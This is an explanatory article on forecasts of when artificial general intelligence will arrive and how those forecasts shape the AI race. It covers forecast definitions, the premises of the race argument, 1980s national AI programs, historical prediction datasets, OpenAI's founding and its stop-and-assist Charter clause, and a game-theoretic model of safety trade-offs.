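# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how they drive and are driven by the AI race

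## What an AGI forecast says, and how it can become a reason not to stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though forecasters differ over the exact definition. People have tried to predict its arrival since the 1950s. The predictions now come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practiced forecasters, models of how much computing power developers will have, and measurements of what current systems can do. Companies and governments use these forecasts to decide how fast to build AI. Some have concluded that AGI is so close that they must not slow down, because a competitor would then build it first, while others conclude from the same dates that everyone has to slow down.

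### What a timeline contains

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is most useful when it gives a probability for each date. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. "AGI by 2035" alone leaves out what counts as AGI, how sure the speaker is, and which conditions must hold until then.

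The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a complete timeline. In April and May 2026, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The milestone was a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work, for no more than five times the cost of the human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

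The words "supposing it does happen" make 2050 a conditional forecast, which assumes that the milestone will be reached at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it will be lowers the chance of reaching it by 2050 to about 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. The same arithmetic gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and a government worried about a rival may care more about that 20% than about any median.

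Other conditions concern the pace of development. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, said in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, and that its members had not all assumed the same thing. Because such a forecast assumes that nobody slows development, it cannot show that AGI will arrive by a given year whatever people do, and citing it as proof that slowing down is hopeless is circular.

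### One forecaster, three dates

The choice of milestone can move a date by years even when nobody disagrees about the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, updated a set of forecasts in early 2026 after watching AI agents complete programming jobs that would take people months or years, provided that checking the result was cheap. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt's table of medians covers wider milestones too:

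| Milestone | Chance by end of 2028 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research only: losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing all the human researchers | 30% | early 2031 |
| All desk work: AI dominates top experts across cognitive tasks | 19% | mid-2032 |
| Physical work as well: AI matters more than people in producing AI hardware and in armed conflict | 17% | late 2034 |

The top and bottom rows are more than three years apart, even though one person made all the forecasts from the same evidence. Making chips and building power plants comes later than AI research because it takes mines, factories and machines that can work in them, while AI research happens mostly on computers.

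The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that for anyone expecting powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. Even "automating" a single sector can mean several things. Cotra's lowest threshold is reached when machines could produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it, because output would fall by 100% if every farmer stopped work tomorrow. The middle threshold is reached when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and the highest when removing the people would raise output, as it now does in chess. Cotra thought AI research was already close to the lowest threshold and expected it to take another couple of years to get from there to the middle one.

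Some gaps between forecast dates come from how people interpret the question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labor, the median was 2116. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed the survey in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, could not see why the second date was so much later, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. The respondents may have been picturing jobs, such as priest, that people will go on doing anyway, or they may not have thought very hard about the question.

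*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, offers a better reason for some late dates. It distinguishes three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is widely used; and it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

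Different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. Greenblatt's 2032 and the expert panel's 2050 both refer, roughly, to AI that can do all desk work. The panel's criteria are a little harder to meet, because the system has to be on sale at a limited price and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, but this explains little of the eighteen-year difference. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

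### The race argument and its premises

The race argument says that a developer or country cannot afford to stop, because AGI is near and a rival would get there first. Company heads have made it in public, and so has a commission that advises the US Congress. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, observes that people usually debate the conclusion and leave the assumptions under it unexamined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rebuild the argument from assumptions much like these:

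1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Rivals will not stop.
4. The speaker would handle AGI better than the rival would.

If AGI is decades away, a developer that stops for a year has plenty of time to make up the lost ground, and governments have time to negotiate. Mateusz adds that chance is more likely to decide who wins a long contest, which makes any plan to win it less valuable. A short timeline removes most of these options. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that leaders who think the contest is existential and will end within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win.

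If the winner gains no lasting advantage, coming second does much less harm. The loser misses out on some profit or influence and catches up later, as companies often do. Strong versions of the race argument therefore assume that the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take control of the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough. The winner may need a very long lead, measured by how long a rival would take to reach its present level, and leads are hard to keep. A rival can steal the trained model, copy its abilities by collecting its answers, or sabotage the data center. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted.

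Supporters of racing have a good reply to this. If AI does the research that produces better AI, progress speeds itself up, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a few months' lead might then grow into a gap that nobody can close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country holds the advantage. That makes a lasting advantage less likely, but someone who thinks the control problem is solvable will still want to pursue it.

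The claim that rivals will not stop is partly factual, and people have been badly wrong about such claims before. *Are you really in a race?* discusses the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962. Those who pushed for them believed that an enemy was racing too, but Nazi Germany had decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a missile build-up in 1958. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each player's best selfish move. Only the latter would justify giving up on coordination, since people who are hurrying by mistake might be persuaded to slow down.

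The last belief is that the speaker would be the better winner. If the rival would do just as well with AGI, the speaker has no reason, for the world's sake, to run extra risks to beat it. A country thinking only of itself needs to believe only that losing would be bad for it. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, questions how much it matters who wins. According to Alexander, China's leader put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of a technology that powerful. This is a guess about why rulers are cruel, and many people will disagree with it.

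A developer can believe that hurrying to build AGI may end in catastrophe and still accept all of the premises.

### An invented example of pausing alone

The following numbers are made up, and serve only to show how the premises interact. A developer values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the developer finishes first, *r* the risk of disaster if it does, *s* the risk if the rival does, and *v* the value it puts on the rival's success. Its prospects are then worth

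*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*v*

If both hurry, the developer wins 60% of the time and the risk is 20% whoever wins. That gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.608. Pausing cuts the risk to 5% for whoever pauses.

| Situation | Developer wins | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Worth to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.608 |
| Developer pauses alone, AGI near | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.446 |
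| Both pause | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.722 |
| Developer pauses alone, AGI far off | 55% | 5% | 20% | 0.667 |

When AGI is near, a unilateral pause, in which one side stops while its rival continues, is the worst choice in the table. The rival then finishes first 80% of the time and is as careless as before, so the pause lowers the overall risk of disaster only from 20% to 17%.

If AGI is further off, pausing alone becomes the better choice, scoring 0.667 against 0.608 for hurrying, because the developer has time to regain its lead and still finishes first 55% of the time. The dangers of each path and the values are the same as before; only the date has changed, and with it the effect of losing time. With these numbers, pausing alone is better as long as the developer keeps at least a 46% chance of finishing first.

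If AGI is again near, but the value of the rival's success rises from 0.4 to 0.9, hurrying is worth 0.768 and pausing alone is worth 0.766. A developer can therefore be quite sure that AGI is coming soon and still have almost no reason to race, if it thinks its rival's success would be nearly as good as its own.

Both sides would rather pause together than hurry together. If the rival's values mirror the developer's, a joint pause raises the rival's prospects from 0.512 to 0.608. But if the developer pauses and the rival carries on, the rival's prospects rise further, to 0.716. A promise to pause therefore gives little assurance unless each side can check on the other or has some other reason to keep its word. Pausing first makes sense for the developer only if it sees at least about a 59% chance that doing so will persuade the rival to follow.

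Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler payoff table. In the racers' view, a country scores 4 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better move whatever the rival does, yet both score less when both race than when both hold back. They then lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the decisive advantage may never come. Racing now gains nothing against a restrained rival, but against a racing rival it still scores 1 rather than 0, so in this table a country is never worse off for racing. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Since the 2010s, researchers have built more formal models of such races, with the same tension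 between speed and safety.

### From forecast to race, and from race to date

Forecasts and racing influence each other. A short timeline makes it believable that AGI is near, which makes stopping seem like a bigger sacrifice. But it is also the best reason to want everyone to stop soon. Whether people who hear the forecast favor continuing or stopping depends largely on whether they think rivals would stop too.

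Competition also changes when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. They cite as a precedent Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and any firm that fell behind expected to lose to those that kept pace. Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". With AGI, a company that believes in a short timeline buys more chips and hires more researchers, and its competitors do the same. Forecasters then have a larger figure for computing power to enter into their models. A race could also delay AGI if rivals started sabotaging one another's data centers.

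A deliberate slowdown also affects when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2026 to simulate the training of the leading AI system, partly to estimate how much policies that cut the computing power available for AI development would delay AI milestones.

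## Early predictions and the first national AI race, 1956 to 2012

The field of artificial intelligence dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and within a year some of its founders were predicting when computers would reach specific goals. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of a talk by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs that could find mathematical proofs. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted. Simon gave no specific date for machines that could handle the whole range of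 problems the human mind can, saying only that they would arrive in "a visible future".

Some of the most quoted early forecasts were more moderate than they sound. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and examined Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed a much shorter forecast to him, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article has at least one factual error, in Alan Turing's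 first name.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made numerical estimates and kept revising them. In 1959 he estimated that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

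Good is better remembered for explaining why the date would matter. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", the same idea as recursive self-improvement. He opened the paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." To show what such a machine might be worth, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes alone had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. In a 1998 note that James Barrat later published in *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", and that international competition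 would keep people from preventing it.

By the early 1970s most AI researchers had grown cautious. A 1972 poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% in more than fifty. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these predictions could still prove right. The fifty years ended in 2022, so now only those who answered "more than fifty" can be right. Governments grew cautious too. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, Britain stopped funding AI research in all but two universities, and the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also reduced its AI funding.

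### Japan's Fifth Generation and the alarm in the West

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s, partly because companies had begun to profit from expert systems and partly because of fear of Japan. Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow job, such as configuring a computer order.

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year program to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, but the fifth was supposed to reason. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) reported in *The fifth generation* that the government planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to match or double that amount. The machines were meant to hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. Kahaner (1993) wrote in *Fifth Generation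 Computer System (FGCS) summary* that the planners wanted a thousand-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. They chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems at Stanford, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published a book on the Japanese program. The book, from which the 1984 magazine text comes, was a must-read on Capitol Hill, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. It contains most of the race argument. They argued that reasoning machines were near, that Japan might have an "unequivocal" advantage in trade and war by the mid-1990s, and that Japan would not stop because its survival as a nation depended on the project. The Christian Science Monitor's *The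 great race*, a review from August 1983, quotes their warning that the United States was two or three years ahead but "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". "We can decide when we shall participate, not if," they wrote, and they wanted to start at once, with a national laboratory.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was unconvinced. In Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he separated the parts of the Japanese plan that were ordinary engineering from those that needed discoveries. He thought parallel machines for logic programming would almost certainly work, but that giving computers common sense required a fundamental scientific advance, which nobody can schedule. When he visited the institute in Tokyo and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He disliked the talk of a "battle to the death" between two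 computer industries, and warned against an American project modeled on the Apollo program. Apollo's planners could map out the whole project in advance and cut whatever was not in the plan. McCarthy thought this approach would be disastrous when nobody knows which research will turn out to matter.

The US government took the alarm more seriously than McCarthy did. Feigenbaum told a House committee in June 1983 that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable, according to Mediagust's *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019). That October, DARPA published *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" to solve military problems. One aim was a tank that could navigate on its own. Congress approved $50 million for the first year, and DARPA had spent over $1 billion by 1993, as War on the Rocks reports. A group of American companies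 also set up a joint research consortium in Texas. Britain responded with the Alvey program, worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid more than half. Alvey restored the AI funding lost after the Lighthill report.

Japan spent roughly what it had planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The hardware reached about 150 million inferences per second, which was within the target range. But *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and had failed to produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Much of it needed the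 project's own special computers to run properly, and the industry had moved toward other designs, so engineers planned to spend two more years adapting it to ordinary machines. These results matched McCarthy's predictions about both the engineering and the discoveries.

The American program didn't produce general machine intelligence either. Its managers changed direction several times, and the work eventually gave way to supercomputers and networks for numerical calculation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* still says that calling the program a failure is misleading, because its goals were so varied and kept shifting.

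### A race on a mistaken forecast

The Fifth Generation differs from the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up because Japan was trying to compete and said so in public, whereas in the earlier cases the feared enemy had decided not to race. The mistake was to treat Japan's hopes as a forecast of what it would build. Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited the institute in August 1982 and found forty researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They predicted a revolution even though they admitted that the institute didn't look like a place for one.

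Given how the Japanese project turned out, the United States would have lost very little by waiting until 1985 to respond. The project's first stage lasted three years, so by then outsiders could have judged how the work on common sense and language was going. Waiting looked reckless because people who argued that the country was in a race assumed Japan would succeed. The American response can still be defended as insurance, since a billion dollars over ten years was not much for a country of that size and the research had other uses.

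The spending also did little to bring AGI closer, because lack of money was not the main obstacle. In the 2020s, by contrast, developers have been able to get more capable systems by buying more computing power, so a race that starts from a mistaken forecast can help make the forecast come true. The goal of the earlier race was also different. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems that companies could sell, with AGI as a distant prospect. Forecasters today can also examine systems that already do months of programming work, whereas in 1982 the most important abilities existed only in the plan.

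The consequences of being wrong have also changed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck worried that America would decline economically and militarily, and few people in the debate thought that building the machines too quickly was itself dangerous. A needless race in the 1980s wasted some money and engineers' time. If advanced AI is hard to control, a needless race today could also lead developers to skip the work that would make it safe.

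### Dates for the singularity

Researchers who later searched for published dates for human-level AI found only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three came from estimating the computing power of the human brain and extending the trend in computer hardware until it matched that estimate. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also started from the brain's processing power, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

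Bostrom belonged to a loose circle of futurists who discussed a coming "singularity", a point beyond which smarter-than-human machines would make the future impossible to predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized the idea in a 1993 essay, in which he forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought a ban would be pointless, because automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing a human judge in conversation that it was a person. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told the blogger Alexander Kruel in a 2011 interview that he saw a 50%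 chance of human-level AI by 2028.

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. The dates from Legg, Kurzweil and Bostrom were all still in the future in December 2026.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

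The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years, but there was some clustering. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away to be proved wrong in time to hurt the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called this evidence weak, but added that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

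Armstrong and Sotala's main result, that experts did no better than non-experts in the sense that their predictions looked the same, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" could mean either an expert's unexplained hunch or a layperson's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, which makes the groups' agreement less surprising. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

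Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the groups no longer look alike. The people trying to build AGI expected it soonest, along with the futurists. This could be because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it, and the table doesn't show which.

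Grace's group, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person and adding a few missing predictions, leaving 65. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, the overall median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The typical predicted time to AI changed little after that, although most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The group found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with startling views are more likely to announce them.

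Even the cleaned data are a poor sample of expert opinion. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists or Kruel's interviewees. The people who assembled the database belonged to some of the same social circles, and would probably have found different forecasts if they had known more machine learning researchers.

### What follows from a bad record

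In 1972, many experts predicted that AGI was fifty or more years away, and few of them discussed it over the next decade. The common argument that nobody should believe experts now because they have always said AGI is twenty years away oversimplifies this history.

A list of failed AGI predictions will show a bias towards optimism whether or not forecasters as a whole have one, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, forecasts of 2080 will have been wrong by fifty years, but a list compiled in 2012 could not have included them.

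A forecaster can also be consistent while repeatedly saying that AGI is twenty years away. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait is twenty years, and after a decade without success it is still twenty years. When the breakthrough does happen, it will come earlier than the latest forecast. Simon and Good were still far too confident in their early deadlines, but past delays are only weak evidence that the predicted date will keep moving back.

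The record supports much more uncertainty, as Armstrong and Sotala also recommended. Experts tend to judge well when they make similar decisions many times and soon find out whether they were right, but forecasting AGI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. Very wide uncertainty weakens both the case for racing because AGI is definitely five years away and the claim that there are decades left to prepare. Later forecasters, who have repeated surveys and measured trends, can at least check some of their predictions along the way.

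The reliability of an AI forecast depends partly on whether AI still requires a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes hard work and money, but that insights are hard to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, which they thought was probably not about to be solved because it had been open since 1859. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers were as powerful as the brain, without showing that no further insight was necessary.

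## Laboratories founded to get there first, and the first models of a race, 2013 to 2020

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which Shane Legg had co-founded. The following year Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, began planning a competitor. They launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory called OpenAI. Many of their emails became public in 2024, some through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and others because OpenAI published them in its own defense. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in order.

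### The emails behind OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. By June, Altman was describing the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a basic requirement.

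The feared competitor was real this time, since DeepMind was openly working on AGI. But Altman's email did not include a date for AGI's arrival. He argued that nobody could prevent AI forever, which is much easier to believe than that nobody could delay it by ten years. If a delay was possible, a well-funded new competitor was likely to shorten it. Altman also assumed that somebody else would be a better winner than Google. Musk later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not seemed to take AI safety seriously enough.

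Competition raised OpenAI's costs from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped OpenAI would turn the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Three months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would lose to it unless it hired the best people in the world.

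Forecasts began to appear in the emails once OpenAI was running. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind didn't build AGI in those years, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of a little over 10%.

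In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made a more detailed forecast that considered whether faster computers would be enough without new ideas. He listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could apply what it learns about one thing to another. He expected researchers to find them once they could run the right experiments in seven to ten days, the longest he thought people could wait for a result and still keep the problem in their heads. He also expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, each overnight experiment would have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, which put AGI in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest.

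Sutskever also predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved and AIs would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020. He was right that computing power would matter enormously. He concluded from his forecast, in the same email, that OpenAI needed large amounts of capital and that, with this money, it would have a real chance to shape the conditions in which AGI arrived.

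Raising that capital meant deciding who would control the company. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all wanted to keep Google from winning, but they could not agree to let one of themselves win instead, and they stopped trusting one another. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. The letter, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes, also questioned Altman's motives.

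Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google at 0% without a dramatic change in resources, and wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and said it expected to need many billions of dollars. Musk's forecast no longer applied once OpenAI had more money.

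### The promise to stop and assist

In April 2018, between Musk's departure and the search for investors, OpenAI published a Charter. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development turning into a race with no time for precautions. It therefore said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

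In the Charter, a short timeline is a reason to stop, whereas developers usually cite one as a reason to keep going. The difference is that OpenAI dropped the assumption that its own victory would be better than a careful rival's. But OpenAI also gave a reason to race in the same document, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough.

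To apply the clause, OpenAI would have to forecast when a particular rival will build AGI, without access to the systems that rival keeps private. A better-than-even chance within two years amounts to a median forecast of less than two years. The forecast also depends heavily on who makes it. In early 2026 Greenblatt thought it unlikely that any AI would do all desk work better than top experts by the end of 2028, so on that view no company was near the trigger. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally thought AGI was here, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). If OpenAI has already built AGI, nobody else can come close to building it first, and the clause can never apply.

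OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival was careful and had good values. The most likely candidates are the companies it competes with most fiercely. In the September commentary *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) described a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic that had pushed both toward ever more powerful models. Two rivals could also meet the Charter's trigger condition at the same time, and the Charter does not specify which one OpenAI would help. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object to two leading companies working together.

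Then someone would need the power to tell a very valuable company to stop. Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company, with the foundation owning about a quarter of the company's stock, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). The foundation formally controls the company, but *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, counts only two of the foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. In a discouraging precedent, OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within days and the board was replaced.

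On paper the promise survives. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that watches OpenAI's restructuring, lists the stop-and-assist commitment as kept along with the rest of the Charter, and the clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. (It is easy to confuse with a separate AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), who traced that clause's history, noted that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026.)

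OpenAI's more recent statements are vaguer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no probability or time limit, and did not repeat the promise to stop competing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that competition helps prevent concentration of power. That view is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing and help whoever is ahead.

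### Two teams and a trade-off

Two years before Altman's first email, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had modeled such a contest, assuming that teams could speed up by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

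Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Capabilities run from 0 to µ, so a higher µ makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 20.

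In an example with two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, so its prospects are worth 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its prospects improve to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team does the same, and both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. At that point, a team that cut another 0.1 would get 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it already has, and a team that added 0.1 would also be slightly worse off. Neither gains by changing its level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

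For *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level settles at µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Halving the enmity in the example restores complete safety. Doubling µ does too, because a small cut in precautions then raises a team's chance of winning by too little to be worth the risk.

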